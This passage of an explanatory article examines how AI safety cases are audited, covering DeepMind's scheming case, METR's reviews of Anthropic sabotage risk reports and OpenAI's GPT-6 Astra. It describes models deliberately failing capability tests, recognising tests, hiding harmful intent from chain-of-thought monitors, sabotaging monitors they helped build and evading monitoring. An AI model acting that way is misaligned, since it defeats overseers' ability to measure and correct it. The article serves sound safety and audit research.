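The reviewers understood that DeepMind had intended the broad claim and had assumed that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. DeepMind presented the case as an inability argument, but because it depends on oversight, it is in effect partly a control argument. A customer who buys the model doesn't get DeepMind's oversight.

The word "model" also changes meaning. The tests mostly examined the base model by itself, while employees might use it as an agent with tools, memory and access to other software. The agent may be capable of stealth even if the base model is not. "Internal deployment" could mean use by DeepMind's staff or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, and oversight may differ greatly between the two.

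### Circular support

A failed awareness test is evidence of inability only if the model did its best. A model with enough situational awareness could recognise the test and fail on purpose. To trust the result, an assessor must therefore assume that the model isn't aware enough to do this, which is close to what the test is meant to show. DeepMind itself listed this doubt. Evidence from outside the tests, such as studies of the model's internal workings or techniques that draw out hidden abilities, could help avoid this circular reasoning. The reviewers found neither in the safety case.

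Circularity is harder to see when it comes from a definition. DeepMind never precisely defined "basic situational awareness". If the phrase means whatever the eleven tests measure, then a model that fails them lacks basic situational awareness by definition. The first premise would then become the claim that a model unable to pass these tests cannot cause severe harm, which nobody has shown.

A safety case can also be circular because it relies on the system's own work. Suppose an AI agent helps write the monitors, tests and logging software that its developer uses to oversee it. The claim that the developer would catch a misbehaving agent depends on the monitor working, and the claim that the monitor works depends on the agent not having sabotaged it. A diagram of the argument may not show this loop, because diagrams rarely record who wrote the monitoring software.

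### CrowdStrike, Knight Capital and DeepMind's side

DeepMind's diagram listed "threat modelling and examples" as support for the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers found only a short paragraph stating that oversight had historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over a company. They gave three counterexamples, from CrowdStrike, Knight Capital and the bank Société Générale, and called the first two especially clear.

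On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In both cases, the harmful change reached an important system without stealth, because ordinary controls failed to stop it.

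How much these examples prove depends on what counts as severe harm. The safety case didn't define it, so the reviewers set their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. Knight Capital's loss was less than half the financial threshold, so it isn't a counterexample by that standard, but CrowdStrike's update is. However, a related DeepMind paper describes severe harms as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and leaves the exact threshold to society, so DeepMind could reply that a computer outage isn't severe enough.

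DeepMind could also point out that both incidents were mistakes, so they refute the broad claim more directly than the narrow one about scheming. They are still relevant to scheming, because a malicious agent could submit a single harmful change through the same weak controls and might need little stealth to do so.

According to the reviewers, DeepMind was open about many of the weaknesses. It wrote that its human baselines "should be taken with a pinch of salt" and called some thresholds "somewhat arbitrary". It still expected the case to hold in the near future, including for the model's immediate successors within four months. The reviewers objected that DeepMind did not estimate the remaining risks or explain why they were acceptable.

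The reviewers judged the case by the standards for a deployment decision, but they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it for one. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a document describing the model and its tests, cites the case, but DeepMind later described its approach to misalignment as exploratory in its safety framework. If the case was a research sketch, its lack of risk targets and a detailed system description is less surprising. The reviewers praised the case as unusually explicit compared with most public justifications for deploying frontier models, and attributed its gaps to the state of the field.

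### Steps for an audit

Barrett and Bloomfield returned to the subject in August with four other authors. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, list questions for finding incoherence in a safety case. Some ask whether the narrative agrees with the technical argument, whether parts of the case contradict one another, and whether terms keep one meaning. Others look for what they call pathological coherence, which an author achieves by leaving out or smoothing over awkward facts. An auditor could combine these questions with the lessons of the DeepMind review as follows:

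1. Write down which decision the case supports. Then copy out every version of the top claim, from the diagram, the abstract, the conclusion and any summary for executives. If they differ, ask the authors which one they mean, and audit the strongest version that a decision-maker might rely on.
2. Take each argument step by itself and write its premises as full sentences. Try to describe a situation in which they are all true and the conclusion is false. If there is one, the step needs another premise or a weaker conclusion.
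3. List the key terms and what each means wherever it appears. Replace the term with its definition and reread the sentence. Specialists may use the same word differently, for example in safety and in security.
4. Trace each claim down to its evidence and check whether the claim reappears among its own supports. Include the people and AI systems that produced the evidence.
5. Collect the assumptions that the top claim needs together, from every branch, and ask for one realistic situation in which they all hold. Check too whether evidence in one branch weakens a claim in another.
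6. Look for missing facts. Read the cited sources for anything that hurts the case, compare it with past incidents, and ask whether anyone disagreed during its preparation.
7. Record every doubt and what became of it, including the doubts that the team rejected.

At least two people should work through steps 2 to 6 separately before comparing notes. If someone has translated the assumptions into formulas, a solver or the consistency rules of Murugesan and colleagues can help with step 5.

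The DeepMind case illustrates the second half of step 5. In one of its stealth tests, models swayed people's decisions 35% to 56% of the time without being detected. This result belongs to the branch about what the model can do, but it also bears on the other branch, which relies on people to oversee the model. The two branches don't contradict each other, because oversight could be strong even if individual overseers are easy to influence, but the case would need an explanation of how.

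The case also shows why step 6 involves reading the sources. DeepMind cited a paper by Richard Ngo and colleagues to support the claim that severe harm requires situational awareness. That paper explains why situational awareness matters for deception. But according to the reviewers, it also discusses alignment failures that don't require situational awareness, and DeepMind's case doesn't mention them.

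One question about pathological coherence is whether a case becomes coherent only because its authors have narrowed the boundary of the system. Narrowing is often the right repair, and the DeepMind reviewers recommended a narrower top claim. It becomes a problem if the decision the case is meant to support stays as broad as before. For instance, a case that covers only the base model cannot justify deploying an agent with tools.

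For step 7, *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record for each doubt. Gohar and colleagues reviewed 46 papers and derived 16 criteria, including who raised the doubt and with what expertise, which version of the case it concerns, what assumptions lie behind it, and what would make someone reopen it. The card also preserves the discussion, because a later reviewer may need to know why the team dismissed a doubt. Gohar and colleagues tried the cards in two case studies of their own but have not yet tested them with other users.

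In their 2025 study of confidence, Barrett and colleagues suggest ordering a long list of doubts by how much each could lower confidence in the top claim, how badly it could damage the logic, how likely it is to be right, and how much work it would take to resolve. A suspected contradiction should rank high because it would undermine the logic and is often easy to check.

### What the trial of the coherence questions tested

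Barrett and colleagues tried out their questions on an invented company, RobotCorp, whose robots share a workspace with people. Its chief executive wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to help write the robots' software. Four people played the safety experts and the decision-maker over twelve weeks, supported by a team leader and the method's developer.

The team first considered reusing DeepMind's safety case, but it assumed Google's own oversight and ruled out only harm far larger than RobotCorp could accept. The company wanted losses from coding failures to stay below $10 million, a hundredth of the reviewers' threshold for severe harm. The team therefore built a case that relied mainly on controls around the agent and kept DeepMind's argument as extra support.

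The coherence questions produced these answers:

| Question | What the team reported |
|---|---|
| Does the narrative match the technical argument? | Unfinished, because the documents were still drafts |
| Do parts of the case conflict? | Two areas of incoherence |
| Are the terms consistent and defined? | A figure replaced "severe harm", but "stealth" and "basic situational awareness" were still poorly defined |
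| Have the authors suppressed awkward facts? | "None identified" |

In the clearest conflict, one part of the case used DeepMind's argument as support while another described that argument as flawed. The team planned to remove it. The other problem was that the team had changed RobotCorp's decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to invest in further controls and evidence. The new decision requires comparing costs and benefits, which the case did not do.

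The answer "None identified" means little unless the team explains how it searched. Greenwell and colleagues' list includes "arguing from ignorance", which means citing a lack of evidence against a claim without having looked thoroughly for any. An audit report should therefore state what the auditors read and whom they asked, especially when they found nothing.

Comparing the case with outside sources was more productive. When the team read British government guidance on insider threats, they noticed that their case had ignored the possibility that the agent might harmfully influence employees or help another attacker reach the company's systems and data. Comparing the document's sections with each other would not have revealed either omission.

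The trial showed that people can apply the questions to a draft and find something useful. It did not measure how many contradictions the questions help people find. Nobody planted errors, no second team reviewed the same case without the questions, and the people who wrote the case also checked it. The evidence for RobotCorp's new controls didn't exist yet, so the team could not check whether one result conflicted with another.

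### Defeater search by AI

In *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues suggested using software to help with manual review, which is slow and requires expensive expertise. Language models are an obvious candidate. The following results come from early studies with models that are now obsolete, so they are a poor guide to what current models can do.

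Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2024), in *CoDefeater*, gave GPT-3.5 claims from two safety cases and asked it to find defeaters. One case, with 61 claims and 103 known defeaters, covered the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams. The other, with 6 claims and 20 known defeaters, covered the battery of a small drone. The model received one claim at a time, without examples or further information about the system. Two of the researchers compared its answers with the defeaters human analysts had found.

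In both cases, GPT-3.5 fully matched more than half of the known defeaters and partly matched more than a third. It entirely missed 17 of the 123 (about 14%). These tended to challenge an unstated assumption. For example, one claim concerned a protection system that watches for the loss of a 10 MHz signal. Human analysts asked whether this was the right signal to watch, since another signal of similar frequency might fool the system, but GPT-3.5 did not raise this issue.

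The researchers asked the model for more defeaters in the drone case and judged five of its suggestions new and realistic. One was that the drone might drain its battery dodging interference such as bird attacks, which do happen. The model also made redundant and far-fetched suggestions, including some about budget constraints. The researchers didn't report how many of these there were, so their results don't show how much time an analyst would spend discarding them.

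The design also made it impossible to find contradictions between claims. A model given only A1, the assumption that a person reviews every change, can flag the possibility that reviewers are careless. But it needs A2 and A3 as well to detect that the company merges more changes than its reviewers can read. The researchers left combinations of claims to future work.

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (Shahandashti, Belle and colleagues, 2023) describes another early but more basic test. The model answered 22 questions about eliminative argumentation, a notation for safety cases that builds confidence by removing doubts. Two experts rated the answers from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (incorrect), and the average was 1.40. Seven of the questions asked for parts of an argument, such as a sample claim with a defeater. The results show that GPT-4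 Turbo knew the notation and could write textbook examples, but not that it could find a flaw in a real case.

AI can also help assess doubts that someone has already found. To get reproducible probabilities for the claims in the cyber case, Barrett and colleagues had language models play the experts in a Delphi exercise, in which experts give estimates and revise them after seeing one another's reasoning. Reproducible estimates may still be wrong, particularly if the simulated experts share a model's blind spots.

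Researchers could test how well a current AI system audits safety cases by planting contradictions between distant sections of several complete cases, mixing in cases without contradictions, and counting both the contradictions found and the false alarms. They could give the same test to people working alone and to people working with the AI system. Barrett and colleagues suggest a similar exercise in which decision-makers would try to find the logical flaw in a plausible AI-written argument. They designed such tests for RobotCorp, but nobody has taken them yet.

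## Testing whether consistent assumptions are true

A witness shows only that the assumptions could all be true together. Suppose the company with the coding agent hires fifteen more reviewers, so that 25 people can read all 1,000 changes a day. The solver now finds a witness, and the company can again claim in its safety case that at most 1% of the agent's harmful changes reach the product. But the solver would also find a witness if A4 put the detection rate at 50% or 5% instead of 99%. The limit on the total probability of conflicting assumptions doesn't help either, because these assumptions no longer conflict. To test A4, somebody has to measure what share of harmful changes the reviewers catch.

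### Ranking assumptions by what depends on them

A team with a hundred assumptions can't investigate them all thoroughly, so it has to decide where to start. One approach is to drop each assumption in turn and see whether the rest still imply the top claim. In the coding case, the claim follows from A1 (every change is reviewed) and A4 alone, so the numbers of reviewers and merges don't seem to matter.

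That result is misleading, because the company can keep the promise in A1 only if its reviewers have enough time. The repaired case relies on each reviewer reading the full 40 changes every day, but A2 sets 40 only as an upper limit. If each can read only 30, the company must either merge 250 changes a day unread or let reviewers skim. So for each assumption, the team should ask what else would be false if it were false, and then recalculate the claim.

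The table does this with the earlier estimate of 36.5 harmful changes a year, or one in 10,000:

| Assumption | How it might fail | Harmful changes reaching the product each year |
|---|---|---|
| (All hold) | | 0.4 |
| The company merges only reviewed changes | It merges 5% unread | 2.2 |
| Reviewers catch 99% of harmful changes | They catch 90% | 3.7 |
| One change in 10,000 is harmful | One in 1,000 is | 3.7 |
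| Each reviewer reads 40 changes a day | Each reads 30, and the company merges the rest unread | 9.4 |

The most damaging failure is of an assumption about the reviewers' pace, which wasn't in the original list. The ranking also depends on how the top claim is worded. For example, the number of harmful changes the agent writes matters if the claim is about the number of back doors in the product, but not if it is about the share of harmful changes that get through.

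The alternatives in the middle column have to be plausible, because almost any assumption looks critical if someone imagines it failing badly enough. The team should also consider how likely each assumption is to fail and how much work it would take to check. They could check the reviewers' pace against staff records in a day. Measuring how often the agent writes harmful code might take months, and the estimate of one in 10,000 could easily be wrong by more than a factor of ten.

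### How much a test result should count

Evidence supports an assumption only if that evidence would be less likely if the assumption were false. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend comparing the probability of the evidence if the claim is true with its probability if the claim is false. The idea goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who used it to break codes in the Second World War.

Suppose an inability argument assumes that a model can't write working exploits, and the model fails a test of that ability. A model without the ability would fail 99% of the time and pass occasionally by luck. A model with the ability would still fail 80% of the time, because the testers prompted it poorly. The likelihood ratio is:

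0.99 / 0.80 ≈ 1.24

If an assessor initially considers both possibilities equally likely, the failed test raises the odds of inability from 1:1 to 1.24:1, which is a probability of 1.24 / 2.24, or about 55%. The assessor has learned almost nothing from the test, even though an unable model would produce just this result.

An assessor who was already 90% sure of the inability would be about 92% sure after the test. The safety case might then report 92% confidence and cite the test, although the assessor had nearly all of that confidence before the test.

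A pass would have been far more informative than the failure. An able model passes 20% of the time and an unable one 1% of the time, so a pass multiplies the odds of ability by 20, which would raise a 50% probability to about 95%. An inability argument needs a test that can rule out an ability, and this poorly prompted test is bad at that, even though it is good at revealing one.

Better prompting would help more than anything else the testers could do. If an able model failed only 5% of the time, the ratio would be 0.99 / 0.05, or about 20, and a failed test would raise the probability that the model lacks the ability from 50% to about 95%. The testers could estimate how often an able model fails by giving the same prompts to a model they know has the ability.

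Repeating the poor test helps only if the failures are independent. Fourteen independent failures would also bring even odds to about 95%. But if there is an 80% chance that the prompt is bad enough to make an able model fail every time, repeating the test cannot raise the ratio above 1 / 0.80, or 1.25. This is one reason the outside reviewers of DeepMind's scheming case gave little credit for nine tests that were variations on one task.

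Bloomfield and Rushby also mention a measure by John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim, which divides the difference between the two probabilities by their sum. The result is near zero for weak evidence and negative for evidence against the claim. The poorly prompted test scores 0.11 and the improved one 0.90.

In most cases, though, Bloomfield and Rushby advise against putting numbers on such judgements, and suggest "low", "medium" and "high" instead. In their example, a developer argues that the program that marks its tests is reliable because it worked well on the previous version of the system. If the requirements have changed since then, that good record is just as likely whether or not the program can judge the new ones, so we can tell without a precise probability that the record is no evidence that it can.

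### Assumptions that may be false without doing harm

Some doubtful assumptions do not harm a safety case. In the study where they invented RobotCorp, Barrett and colleagues distinguish useful assumptions from felicitous falsehoods, a term from the philosopher Catherine Elgin.

People accept a useful assumption to reason from it, whether or not it is true. The coding company might assume that its agent is trying to get back doors past the reviewers. The assumption may well be false, but safeguards that stop a hostile agent will usually stop a careless one too.

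A felicitous falsehood is a deliberately inaccurate description that makes something important easier to see. For example, the estimate of 36.5 harmful changes a year treats every day the same, although a real agent probably makes more mistakes on unfamiliar tasks. This simplification doesn't change the yearly average, so it is true enough for estimating that average.

The assumption that harmful changes occur independently isn't true enough for every purpose. The earlier estimate that ten reviewers, reading 40% of the changes, would let about 1.5 harmful ones through before catching one depends on this assumption. If the agent instead writes twenty harmful changes in one day, and the company merges that day's code before anyone reacts, about twelve will reach the product. Someone therefore has to reassess a simplification whenever it is used to support a new conclusion.

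An unresolved doubt is a defeater when the decision depends on it. Barrett and colleagues ask decision-makers to keep a register of whatever they don't fully understand and to record whether the decision depends on each entry. For example, a decision-maker may not know how an evaluation works internally, which is acceptable if only its result matters. If the decision does depend on the missing knowledge, the decision-maker has to acquire it, justify relying on someone else's understanding, or refuse to decide.

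In the coding case, one defeater is that the trial's planted changes may have been too easy to spot, because the 1% figure comes directly from the trial. Barrett and colleagues also say that a decision-maker who feels vaguely uneasy should look for the cause and, if the unease persists, add it to the list of defeaters.

A team could easily abuse the "true enough" category by putting any inconvenient falsehood in it. A sensible safeguard is to make the team state how far the truth could depart from the simplification before the top claim fails. The team can get this limit from the calculation used to rank the assumptions.

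### What developers' safety policies state

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve AI companies on 65 criteria. One criterion is whether a company states the assumptions that must hold for processes such as safety cases to show that a model won't escape human control.

Google DeepMind scored highest, with 50%. Its policy acknowledges that such processes need assumptions, for instance about what a model is inclined to do, but doesn't list the assumptions behind any particular process. Ten of the twelve companies scored 10% or less.

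The scores measure what companies wrote in their policies, which may differ from what they do. They also date from December 2025, so they don't cover later documents, such as the Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI (2026) published in May. A company can also state its assumptions outside its general policy, as Anthropic did in reports on individual models. Anthropic let outsiders examine those reports.

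### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, tested that conclusion for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

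METR began by sending Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that it expected its own assessment to depend on. Among them were:

- Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a relevant ability.
- METR's access to the model was good enough to match the best performance Anthropic had seen.
- The model did not do so much computation between one visible word and the next that it could work out something complex out of sight.
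- Anthropic had not penalised the model for writing about deception or other misbehaviour in its chain of thought, the reasoning that it writes out before answering.

Anthropic's answers are confidential, but METR described how one of them changed. Anthropic first replied that training had put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought. After a single follow-up question from METR asking for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The people who knew the system best had given a wrong answer, apparently in good faith.

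This assumption mattered because a clean chain of thought is good evidence of harmless intentions only if a model with harmful intentions would probably reveal them there. If training penalises such admissions, a harmful model may learn to leave them out. A clean chain of thought would then be likely whether or not the model had harmful intentions, so the likelihood ratio would be close to 1.

METR also tried to check the answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them. It had completed only one interview by the time it published, and found no substantial inconsistencies. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but wanted the report to identify which pieces of evidence would have changed the conclusion if they had come out differently, the same ranking that the coding company needs.

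METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) covers a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR again agreed that the risk was very low, but was uncertain about one of the four main claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests.

METR criticized the report partly for leaving out an assumption. The report listed the claims that would have to stay true for its conclusion to apply to future models. METR wanted the list to include the claim that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale, since such a developer might have weaker safeguards. According to METR, Anthropic had included this claim in the 2025 report.

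METR disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment tests were. It expected that the model could recognise many of the artificial scenarios as tests, and it knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. Anthropic also hadn't specified what kind or frequency of misbehaviour would count as a sign of dangerous goals. Without that, nobody can estimate how likely the test results would be if the model did have such goals.

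Planting flaws in a model and seeing whether auditors find them can help with that estimate, if the flaws are realistic. Anthropic cited trials of this kind in its 2025 report. METR was not surprised that the auditors succeeded, because the planted behaviour was broad, common and easy to trigger. The trials gave little evidence of whether the auditors would catch something subtle.

The evidence about Opus 4.6's abilities was also weak in places. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey that asked 16 staff whether better tooling could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. Three originally called this likely and two thought it was already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up, which made the result a unanimous "no". METR worried that the follow-up had put pressure on them. If it did, the survey was likely to end in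 a unanimous "no" even if the model was capable.

METR's verdict needs the same scrutiny. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the March review, and a favourable review is weaker evidence if an unfavourable one might never have been published. Anthropic did let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people could have noticed a veto, and METR reports that it only had to make one minor point less revealing. METR hopes to limit Anthropic's control to redactions in future. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve policies, and none of them promises not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings.

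METR then examined Anthropic's argument about AI systems that automate AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) again criticises staff surveys. It also points out that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely, whereas Anthropic had in effect assumed that the danger begins only with full automation.

### Assumptions that events overtook in 2026

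Developers often test a model's hacking ability with its safeguards switched off, on the assumption that nothing it does can reach a real computer. The July attack on Hugging Face showed that this assumption can fail. The lack of earlier incidents had never been strong evidence for it, because earlier models may have been too weak to find the gaps in the test environment.

The assumption that a test environment is isolated needs its own evidence, such as attempts by skilled people and capable models to break out. A safety case also has to consider that testing itself could cause harm. An agent that reaches the internet may also look up answers there, which can make its test scores misleading.

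The assumption that a model's reasoning is readable is also in doubt. Many control arguments rely on a monitor that reads the model's chain of thought to detect harmful plans. OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra in September. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI acknowledges in its safety overview that the model's chain of thought is substantially harder to monitor. OpenAI concluded that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions.

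That finding comes mostly from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so it mainly shows what Astra can do when instructed. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking text, and found it less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to break security and safety restrictions. But a developer whose safety case relied on the model being unable to evade the monitor would now have to argue that it won't. This replaces part of a control argument with a trustworthiness argument, which needs different evidence.

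Some experts are more concerned about future models. Astra uses looped Transformers, which can run the same layers several times before producing a word. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts feared other companies would copy the technique and extend it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting group, urged OpenAI to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable.

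METR's 2025 checklist already included an assumption about the amount of computation between visible words. A developer that adopted looped Transformers would have had to reconsider its answer to that item. A vaguer assumption, such as "the monitor can follow the model's reasoning", might have stayed in the safety case without anyone noticing that the design had changed.

### Expiry conditions and monitoring

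An assumption that is true on the day of approval may be false a month later. A safety case can therefore include an expiry condition for each important assumption, meaning a date or an observation that ends the approval unless someone renews it.

Some documents already have such limits. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of the AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, covers a stated window of about four weeks. METR's review of the automated-research argument applies only to Opus 4.6 and less capable models, which excludes the newer Claude Mythos Preview. According to Stelling and colleagues, Anthropic's policy schedules new evaluations at fixed intervals and after a set increase in computing power, and Naver's requires them every three months or when performance increases sixfold.

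The ranking calculation can also give the threshold for an expiry condition. Suppose the coding company can tolerate one harmful change a year in its product. If the agent writes 36.5 harmful changes a year, the reviewers have to catch at least 97.3% of them, so approval should lapse if their detection rate falls below that.

The company could measure how often reviewers catch harmful changes by regularly planting known ones and removing any the reviewers miss. To be 95% confident that reviewers catch more than 97.3% of them, it would need to see 108 planted changes caught in a row. But even reviewers who catch 99% would do that only about a third of the time. The company therefore has to plant several hundred changes and allow for a few misses, or its approval will keep lapsing even when the reviewers are good enough.

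The absence of an alarm from a monitor is also evidence, and the same ratio measures its strength. In its March review, METR recommended that Anthropic extend monitoring of its Claude Code coding tool from 10% of use to nearly all of it. If a perfect monitor checks a random tenth of sessions and the model misbehaves in just one, the monitor has a 90% chance of missing it. The absence of an alarm then multiplies the odds that the model never misbehaved by only about 1.1. If the model misbehaves in twenty sessions, the chance of missing them all drops to about 12%, and the multiplier rises to about 8. Light monitoring can therefore provide good evidence against frequent misbehaviour, but little against one isolated act of sabotage.

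Older industries have worked on connecting such measurements to the safety case. Jaradat (2018), in *Contracts-based Maintenance of Safety Cases*, proposes recording thresholds for selected safety requirements and comparing them with operating data. He also links parts of the design to parts of the argument, so engineers can see which claims a change affects and avoid redoing the rest. AI companies' policies seem less developed. Six of the twelve that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored 10% or less for monitoring whether safeguards still work. Anthropic's policy is one of the better ones, and for its ASL-3 safeguards the company commits to stating in advance what evidence would show that a deployed system is within the accepted level of risk.

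Withdrawing approval doesn't undo what has already happened. For RobotCorp, Barrett and colleagues list three timing problems: the delay between detecting a fault and responding, growth in the agent's abilities while the claim is still in force, and code already in robots that customers have bought. The coding company would have a similar problem. If it measured the detection rate monthly and found that it had fallen, up to 30,000 doubtful changes would already be in the product, and re-reading them would take all 25 reviewers 30 days. Weekly checks would cut that to 7,000 changes and 7 days.

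Assumptions about training runs are even harder to test, because the model changes while the safety case is in force. The safety documentation that OpenAI proposed in September for such runs can't assume the model is the same as when it was last tested. If testers evaluate the model weekly, the safety case has to assume a limit on how much the model's abilities can grow in a week, and require them to stay at least that far below the dangerous level.

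The proposal already contains something like expiry conditions, since a run should stop progressing if the model recognises tests too often. But the developer has to be able to measure how often that happens. METR warned in its October 2025 review that Opus 4 might learn to recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. The model would then never reach a threshold based on what it writes, and the run would continue on an assumption that had failed.
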